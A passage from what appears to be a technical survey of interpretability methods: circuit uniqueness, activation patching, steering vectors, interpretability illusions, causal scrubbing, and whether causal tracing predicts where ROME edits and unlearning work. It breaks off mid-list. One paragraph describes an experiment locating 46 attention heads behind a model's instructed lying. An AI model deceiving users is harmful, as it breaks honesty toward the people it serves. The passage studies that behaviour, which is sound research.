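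The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, which is almost exactly what chance predicts for circuits this accurate. The circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, and two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy (0.88² + 0.12²) and on 92% at 96% accuracy. The circuits' kappa may therefore also have been close to zero.

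The better evidence for a single mechanism is the shared core, along with the fact that the model still worked after the researchers swapped internal activations between common and rare words. They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. When they trained small models to use two separate rules, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

A low kappa isn't good evidence for separate mechanisms either. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size gave the correct answer about 51% of the time. We can learn little about how the model does the task from circuits that can't do it. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were correct about 95% of the time, but they made few errors to compare. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also fail on different prompts because they are missing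 different pieces.

Circuits can have similar average scores but make different mistakes, and neither fact is enough to determine how many mechanisms there are. Swapping activations between Mahale's most accurate circuits would be a more direct test. The difference in mistakes still matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict when the model will fail.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

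By keeping the group small, Yavuz avoided having to choose which combinations to test. The second study tests all 4,096 subsets of twelve MLP neurons on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then answer "Scar".

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

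| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Of the flipped answers, those that separate subsets could each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts the cases in which two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause the flip. Most flips needed far fewer than 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

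The usual control, 12 random neurons, would have made the selected group look special in all three models. It couldn't have shown that either half of the group might do just as well on its own.

These neurons' effects mostly added up, so they work more like votes than like a main part and a backup. Suppose the logit for "Scar" is 3 higher than the logit for the other answer, and each neuron shifts the difference by 1. Any four neurons will flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the difference is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Whether separate groups can each flip the answer therefore depends on the model's confidence, even when the neurons are the same.

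The data fit this explanation. When the model's initial preference was below 4 logits, separate subsets could each flip the answer in 13 of 15 cases. Above that, they could do so in only 4 of 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the questions differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. The explanation also fits the differences between models. If effects added up exactly, two separate subsets could both succeed only when the whole group's effect was more than twice the initial preference. The median ratio was 1.5 in Qwen, where such subsets were least common, and about 1.8 or 1.9 in the other two models.

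A group of neurons can therefore look unique or replaceable depending on how hard the question is for the model. A researcher who starts with questions the model answers confidently may find one group that seems indispensable, then find several substitutes for it when testing harder questions.

The experiment shows which patches are enough to produce the wrong answer, but not what the model needs to produce the right one. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is just disruption. The search for alternatives covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so there may be others elsewhere.

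### Concentrated and distributed routes

Some computations do seem to depend on one place. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a sequence of moves, and also looked for the route by which an edited state affects the next step. They used two sets of rules, each with eight possible states, and in both the order of the moves matters.

Under one set of rules, the edit's effect depended almost entirely on a single attention connection in layer 22 of a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing that connection eliminated 94% of the effect, and restoring it brought the effect back. Removing comparable connections did little, and the result held on new data.

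Under the other set of rules, removing any single part took away no more than 24%. A route of four connections accounted for 68.7%, leaving nearly a third unexplained. The 24% figure doesn't show whether the four connections divide the work or partly cover for one another, because single removals would have small effects in both cases. Removing the connections in pairs would help distinguish the two. If they divide the work, the losses should roughly add up, but if they can cover for one another, removing two together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

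The internal state was compact under both sets of rules. Changing the activation along one or two directions was enough to get the full effect of the edit. But the route was equally compact under only one set of rules, so a researcher could not have safely inferred a compact route from the compact state. Information can sit in a very small part of the activation space while many parts of the model use it.

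### What non-uniqueness rules out

If a second set of parts passes the same test, the first set is not unique. The first set may still be able to control the behaviour, or be sufficient for it, because several sets can be sufficient at once. Finding a second set also doesn't show where the weights store the relevant information.

If B can take over from A, the model doesn't need A, but it may still need at least one of the two. We can test whether the pair is necessary by removing both. The name movers, for example, weren't necessary by themselves, but they and all their backups might be necessary as a group.

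Finding a part that can do a job is more informative when few other parts can do it. If 20 of a model's 1,024 heads can each do the job, a random head has about a 2% chance of being one of them, so finding one is informative, but if 500 can, finding one means very little. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and theirs performed better every time. A huge number of circuits may be able to copy text, but they are still a tiny fraction of the possible ones. By contrast, Wang and Veitch found that trained edits worked at 5 of 24 random heads. The studies used different models and tasks, but this suggests that places where an edit can steer a model are much more common than sets of parts that can do the work by themselves.

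Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict or control what a network does. That seems right for steering a behaviour, but not for disabling or monitoring it.

An operator who wants to do either also needs to find the alternatives, and can look for them by removing the selected heads and running the search again, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup name movers. The operator adds each new set of heads to a list and keeps searching until removing every head on the list stops the behaviour. Even then the list may be incomplete, because the behaviour could return on other prompts, and because it may have stopped only because removing so many heads damaged the model.

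## Edits that push a model outside its normal range

A model may have several ways of computing the same answer on ordinary text. An edit can also make the model reach that answer through a computation it never uses on ordinary text, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which kind of computation produced it.

The risk is greatest with steering, because steering edits often push parts of a model far outside their normal range, the values they take on ordinary inputs. At its chosen strength of 15, inference-time intervention shifts every selected head's output by 15 standard deviations at every token. Ordinary inputs would almost never move a head that far, so the edit's success is weak evidence about what the heads do within their normal range.

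### Oversized steering vectors

Shih and colleagues compared steering vectors with the changes that models make naturally. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new word. In other prompts they shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads on the correct prompts to make a steering vector, then added it at the last token of the shuffled prompts.

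For each of two models, they picked a task, layer and strength where steering worked well. As a benchmark, they replaced the last token's vector with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This edit produced the right answer every time. The table gives the effects of other edits as a share of the benchmark's effect.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
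|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked without recreating the activation the model normally has at that point. The selected heads may still matter to the task, since a natural change at one token and one layer could be too small to change the behaviour by itself.

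The direction of the vector mattered in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the answers worse. In Qwen, three of the four did better than the right vector, and one of them came from a different task. A researcher who tried only the right vector in Qwen could easily have mistaken the model's sensitivity to large edits for evidence about the past tense.

### Waking an inactive pathway

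An edit doesn't have to be large to use an unnatural route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units fires only when h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄, where the four h's are the activations it reads. That never happens on natural inputs:

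| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference of means to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). h₁ + h₂ is then 1 and h₃ + h₄ is 0.5, so the silent unit fires, and its signal alone changes the classification to A. Adding the same vector to the other B input also changes the classification to A, but through a unit that some natural A inputs use. The two edits look equally successful from the classifications alone.

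#### The two-direction example

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can produce a similar effect. They studied subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from another run. In the simplest case it copies the part along one direction, v, a vector of length 1:

h → h + (p′ − p)v

Here p is how far the original activation extends along v, and p′ is how far the activation from the other run does.

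Their simplest network takes a number, x, and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. It is also present in h₁, but the output does not depend on h₁. The value of h₂ is always 0, but changing it would affect the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching h₃ makes the output 5. Patching h₁ has no effect because the output ignores it, and patching h₂ has no effect because it is 0 in both runs.

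Suppose we instead patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values, changing them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when we patch h₃, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The two runs differ along v only because of h₁, which has no effect on the output. But patching along v also changes h₂, which never changes naturally, and this changes the output.

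#### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names and has to keep track of which came first. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model act as if the names had swapped places, and so choose the wrong one. They did this in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

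| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the MLP, the next step is its output matrix, which turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions don't affect the output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the three main heads that copy the name as the next step.

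The MLP result follows the same pattern as the result in the small network. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones had an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

### The reply

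In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check for illusions can rule out a genuine direction.

Their example is h₃ in the small network. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction has no effect on it. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch with this shortened vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks like an illusion.

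But the patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length brings the output back to 5. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, which seems to be a mistake.) The check still doesn't distinguish h₃ from the misleading diagonal, which also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both reduce to it. The check can be informative only in a network with more output dimensions, such as GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the small network are somewhat artificial, since describing its hidden values in rotated coordinates would make the diagonal the genuine direction.

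Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 result because patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts often contribute to one answer, so a part is important if patching it reliably removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if patching it alone can't change the answer.

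Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger for another experiment in the original paper, which concerned facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the directions may not work for any other pair.

Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and also conclude that the MLP has hardly any information about the order of the names. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to call a direction that controls the answer anyway. It is not an illusion if the goal is only to control the answer, but it is misleading as evidence that the model normally tracks name order in that MLP. Patching the whole MLP would have shown that.

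#### How often trained directions use such routes

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt, but could affect the answer if an edit pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off after an edit showed whether the edit had relied on them.

When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful edits along trained directions relied mostly on pathways that Liu and Chen had planted, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. When the models had to choose a singular or plural verb, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. These results are a good reason to be careful with trained edits, including those that Wang and Veitch made at random heads. They don't show how often such pathways occur naturally, because Liu and Chen built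 theirs to be easy to use.

Measuring how unusual the edited activation looked didn't help much. With "he" and "she", the edits that succeeded through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than the other successful edits were. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting each MLP neuron in later layers to the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared.

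In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods. It flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers trained directions but excluded the places where a genuine signal would most obviously be. Those cases are suspicious, but nobody knows the right mechanism there.

### Installation, removal and rescue

A more direct approach is to use only values that the model produces naturally, and to measure how much of a natural difference in behaviour they account for. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, do this with pairs of inputs. The target input, c₁, shows the behaviour more than the comparison input, c₀. A feature, meaning some measurable part of the model's activations, has the value Z₁ on the target and Z₀ on the comparison. Y(c, Z) is the average amount of the behaviour on input c when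 the feature has value Z. The natural difference is

D = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

**Installation** puts the target's value into the comparison input and measures how much of the behaviour appears:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] ÷ D

**Removal** puts the comparison's value into the target input and measures how much of the behaviour disappears:

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] ÷ D

**Downstream rescue** starts with an edit to an earlier part of the model that weakens the behaviour on the target input. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores the feature to Z₁ later in the model, and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. Its denominator is the damage from the earlier edit, not D:

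rescue = [Y(restored) − Y(damaged)] ÷ [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(damaged)]

For example, Che and Li asked Llama 3.1 8B about 400 people, films, songs and cities it knew and 400 it didn't. It declined to answer 120 of the questions about known ones and 299 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. They then edited a single direction, the difference between its average activations on known and unknown names:

- Installation raised the 120 to 280, which is 160 ÷ 179, or 0.89.
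- Removal lowered the 299 to 287, which is 12 ÷ 179, or 0.07.
- An earlier edit lowered the 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262. That is 13 ÷ 50, or 0.26.

Installation tests whether a feature is sufficient. Che and Li measure how much the model uses a feature by taking the larger of the removal and rescue results, because either test alone can miss one that it uses.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
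|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, added directly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Grammar features, matched exactly | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

#### The unknown-entity feature

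The two entity features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Earlier researchers had found that one feature tended to be active on names the model didn't know, and that steering with it made the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this. With steering, Gemma declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

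They then edited the feature at a single token. On a new set of questions, Gemma declined 37.0% without an edit. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, gave 38.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Setting it to 117.8, the value steering had reached, gave 49.0%. The highest natural value on those questions was 31.7.

Swapping natural values between paired questions also had little effect, but 148 pairs is a small sample. The 95% interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for a third of the difference or none of it. Steering had changed the feature by about 25 times the average difference between paired questions, so its much larger effect is unsurprising.

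A test of the known-entity feature gave clearer results. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") instead of a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points of that gain. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the information was at that token, but this feature didn't carry it.

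These tests can detect an effect when there is one. Gemma has another direction, linked to refusing instructions, and setting that one to its natural average raised refusals by 29 points.

#### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

In Llama, installing the known–unknown direction is nearly enough to produce the difference, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it eliminates most of the difference, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter. This is what we would expect if any one of several parts could produce the difference in Llama, while Gemma needed several together. There are other possible explanations, because later layers may compensate for an edit, and each pair used two different names, which could differ in other ways. Someone who ran only the installation test would conclude that the direction matters more in Llama, while someone who ran only the removal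 test would conclude that it matters more in Gemma.

#### Two ways to write the same values

The grammar features are 147 features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that help it choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Che and Li tested them on 232 pairs of phrases with new nouns.

The values were written into the model in two ways. The first method added each feature's direction to the residual stream, in proportion to the desired change in that feature's value. But when many features are added this way, the values the autoencoder computes from the edited stream don't exactly match the requested ones. The second method searched for a change to the stream that made them match almost exactly.

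The more exact method reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, although the model produced the right verb on about 99% of the pairs with each method. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's features, and the two methods change the stream differently, so giving a feature a natural value does not fully describe an edit.

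### Causal scrubbing

A high installation score shows that a part's values carry the difference between two inputs, but not what those values represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a claim about what each part represents by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. It is for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activations on these inputs should be interchangeable. The full method makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows:

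1. Write down which parts matter, what each one represents and how they are connected.
2. Pick an input and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that matters, pick another random input for which the thing it represents has the same value, and use the part's activation from there. Do the same for the parts that feed into it.
4. For every other part, use the activation from any random input.
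5. Repeat this many times and compare the model's average performance with its normal performance.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis was that three attention heads do the final checks, such as whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Scores run from 0%, for randomly shuffled labels, to 100%, for the normal model. Two versions of the hypothesis that also explained how some of the heads get their information scored 88% and 84%. Explaining all three heads lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong.

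The method can also help researchers improve an explanation. A simple explanation of heads that continue repeated text recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. After the researchers revised it to let the heads compare three tokens at a time and added some missing connections, it recovered 86%.

A wrong account can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one a head represents. An account can also score too well if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, because scrubbing those parts removes their harmful effect. A co-author later wrote that explanations look bad under the method because they are "unimpressive", and that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

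### Testing a set of attention heads

For a set of heads, the feature is the list of their outputs, o_h, at chosen tokens. The researcher pairs inputs on which the behaviour differs, then copies the outputs of all the selected heads from one run into the other.

Campbell and colleagues' experiment on lying includes two of the three tests. Llama's accuracy on science statements differed by 91.8 points between the honest and lying runs. Patching the 46 selected heads raised accuracy in the lying run by 78.6 points, so the installation score is about 0.86. The opposite patch lowered accuracy in the honest run by 76.7 points, so the removal score is about 0.84. Both scores are high, at least for that pair of prompts. The third test, rescue, would edit an earlier layer to make the honest model answer wrongly, then restore the 46 heads.

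Swaps in the style of causal scrubbing could also help show what the 46 heads carry. The researcher would keep the instruction to be honest and copy the heads' outputs from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. The model should still judge the false statement to be false if the heads carry only the instruction, but should call it true if they carry the model's judgement of the statement.

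Whole heads are easier to test than autoencoder features in one respect, because a researcher can set o_h exactly. They are also less exposed to the problem that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP, because a head's output matrix usually maps its output to a higher-dimensional space and so doesn't have to discard anything. Later layers may still ignore much of what the head writes, so it is worth checking that patching along one direction has no larger effect than patching the whole head.

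Testing the heads as a group also matters. Wu and colleagues trained directions for name order in the most relevant attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Patching along these directions changed the answer as intended 0% of the time for any single head, less than 20% for the two most important heads together, and about 48% for the layer's full output.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Even if every copied value is natural, the model may end up in a state that no input would produce. Suppose the values of two activations, plotted as a point, always stay within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some mixture will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes, which means that the values one part can take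 don't depend on the others.

Attention heads in a trained model almost certainly depend on each other. Patching 16 of 1,024 heads combines their outputs on one input with the rest of the model's activations on another. Copying more activations reduces this mismatch, but copying all of them reproduces the other run and can't show where a behaviour is located. Causal scrubbing mixes even more inputs, with activations from up to 51 in a single run of the bracket model.

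An unnatural combination may be harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers. It may also matter only in some contexts. In an extended version of their small network, Grant and colleagues found that an edit that correctly produced class A also made the network more sensitive to a separate signal for class C. After the edit, a signal of 0.8 would produce C, though signals below 1 normally don't. Testing the edit without that signal would not have revealed the problem.

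Liu and Chen planted pathways that spread their signal over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, then tried to detect the unnatural combinations. Checking each neuron's range worked poorly in most settings. Comparing whole patterns of neurons with natural ones helped in several cases but did no better than guessing for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

This makes their low figures for unmodified models less reassuring. The test behind those figures detected 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. It also examined only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could have missed a route through attention heads.

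Researchers can train an edit to rely less on such pathways. In GPT-2 Small, Liu and Chen penalized edits during training for pushing later layers away from their natural patterns. On "he" and "she", for the pathways that were easiest to detect, the share of successes that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented the training from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

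## Whether finding a location predicts where edits work

Researchers usually argue that if an edit to certain heads worked, the behaviour is located in those heads. They can also test the link in reverse. If another method has already located a behaviour, edits there should work better than edits elsewhere. If they work no better, an edit's success depends on something other than location.

Most of these tests use facts, because it is easy to change a fact and check the answer. They cover layers and MLPs more than small sets of attention heads, so their results may not carry over exactly to heads.

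### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is a form of patching that looks for the parts of a model that carry a fact. It runs the model three times:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.
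3. Keep the noise, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the lost probability comes back.

The result is a fraction:

tracing effect = [P(restored) − P(noised)] ÷ [P(original) − P(noised)]

An effect near 1 means restoring the activations is enough to bring back the answer. Averaged over many facts, MLPs have the largest effect in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

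ROME, the method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, builds on this finding. It treats the matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key for the subject, k, into a value for what the model knows about it, v, so that Wk = v. Training finds a new value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then makes a rank-1 change to the matrix, Δ, so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

ROME's developers used the average tracing results to decide which layer to edit. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, they chose layer 6.

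### Tracing does not show which layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each one with a false answer, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

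At layer 6, the edit worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts well away from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

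These percentages slightly overstate how decisive the result is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably reflects weaker results at that one layer. There was little other variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did hardly any better on a harder measure, whether the edit also worked on paraphrases of the prompt. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

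The facts might also have been spread over so many layers that any edit would affect part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were most concentrated, and tracing added only 0.2 points. They also tried locating facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them, and got the same result.

The researchers then made the editing task more like tracing, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The table shows the largest increase in explained variance from tracing across ROME, a related method that edits several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning.

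| Task | What the edit has to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the name was noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the name is noised | 3.2 points |

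Tracing helped most in predicting the success of fact forcing, where the edit has to recover the right answer from a noised name, as restoring activations does. Nobody needs to make that edit in practice, and the choice of layer still mattered far more than the tracing result.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing could correctly identify where the model carries a fact without predicting where an edit will change the answer.

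Another possibility is that tracing is a poor way to locate facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so tracing can't simply be finding the one layer that stores the fact. A measure this unstable would be a poor predictor of whether edits work, even if the fact's true location mattered a great deal.

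Later work still found tracing a poor way to choose a layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing each fact at every layer. On a set of biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 0.89 when they used each fact's own best layer, 0.83 when they used the best single layer for all facts, and 0.69 when they used the layer chosen by tracing. They picked the best single layer by its results on the same facts, which gives it an advantage. But layers picked on other data also worked well, so some layers seem to be good for editing almost any fact.

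### The same edit in five models

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied long calculations that fail because the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. They tested five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

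For each error, the researchers replayed the model's own solution up to the wrong sign. At every layer, they converted the residual stream into scores for plus and minus and measured how far the wrong sign was ahead. In each pair, this lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers for between 70% and 100% of clear errors.

They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at a few late layers that seemed to write the sign, and counted how many incorrect minus signs became plus signs.

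| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Wrong minuses flipped, determinants | Wrong minuses flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Most of these figures include the cases the researchers used to design the edit. On new cases, success ranged from 4% to 93% across the ten pairs. The 93% comes from Llama on integration, where the edit flipped 13 of 14 errors. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923, so the effect depended on the direction.

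Agarwal and colleagues call Phi-4 the best-localised model because its errors peaked late most consistently. But peaking late is a weak form of localisation, because the last quarter of Llama is 20 layers and any model has to select a token before it writes it. In four of the five models, the sign also usually peaked late in plain subtraction problems, which the models nearly always got right. Phi-4's push towards a sign was spread over about 15 layers, so it might be the worst-localised of the five if localisation is measured by how few layers are involved. The study shows that how late a model writes a sign doesn't predict how easily an edit can change it, though the number of layers involved still might.

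The edit also had to overcome a very large lead in Phi-4, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. When the researchers adjusted the edit's strength for each case, about half of the signs flipped, so the low figures partly reflect an edit that was too weak.

They suggest that Phi-4's layers back each other up, which would be a form of self-repair. But simultaneously replacing the outputs of its 15 most important layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. Backup among those layers can't explain such a small drop, because the edit replaced all their outputs. Perhaps their contribution is nearly constant, so the average preserves it, as it did for Yavuz's "capital-city" neurons. Or much of the lead may come from elsewhere.

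Their other explanation is that an edit works on layers that always push towards minus, but not on layers that strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen. Llama fits this badly, because they describe its main layer as purely the second kind, but it had the highest success rate of all.

The successful edits didn't show where the mistakes came from either. On determinants, the edit that corrected Llama's wrong minuses also changed 131 of 138 correct minuses, but left all 72 correct pluses unchanged. It controlled whether Llama wrote a minus, regardless of whether a minus was correct. Someone who tested only the errors could have concluded that the edit had located the source of Llama's sign mistakes.

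None of this involved a small set of heads. Zeroing candidate heads one at a time lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits, so no single head seemed to determine the sign.

### What a successful or failed edit says about a location

A failed edit doesn't show that the location is wrong, because the edit may be too weak or badly designed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives an example. Diffusion language models fill in blanks, often several at a time and in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo found that the best place to edit a fact was about the same as in ordinary models, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Edits worked when the new answer was one token long, but success fell sharply with longer answers.

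The problem was the edit's training rather than its location. The edit had been trained only on completely blank answers, but the model also has to work with half-finished ones. When Park and Jo included half-finished answers in the training, edits at the same location recovered much of their success.

A successful edit doesn't confirm a location either. Suppose ROME works 99% of the time at the layer that stores a fact and 96% of the time at other layers, which is roughly in line with its scores in GPT-J. Success at a given layer is then only about 1.03 times as likely if that layer stores the fact as it is if the layer doesn't.

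### Unlearning facts from a known location

If edits at a supposed location work no better than edits elsewhere, the localisation method may have picked the wrong place. Researchers can rule this out by planting knowledge in parts of the model they choose beforehand. This also avoids judging one localisation method by its agreement with another, which *LACUNA* (2026) describes as circular.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Using invented facts about invented authors, they first tried three existing localisation methods on two models. Each method picked a tenth of the model's value vectors (the rows of the MLP output matrices), and the researchers trained only those vectors to remove the target facts. Training a random tenth gave a better trade-off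 between forgetting and remembering in both models, though on Llama it was barely better than two of the methods.

They then gave the facts a known location:

1. Train the model on the facts it should keep.
2. Pick a tenth of the value vectors at random and teach the model the other facts by changing only those.
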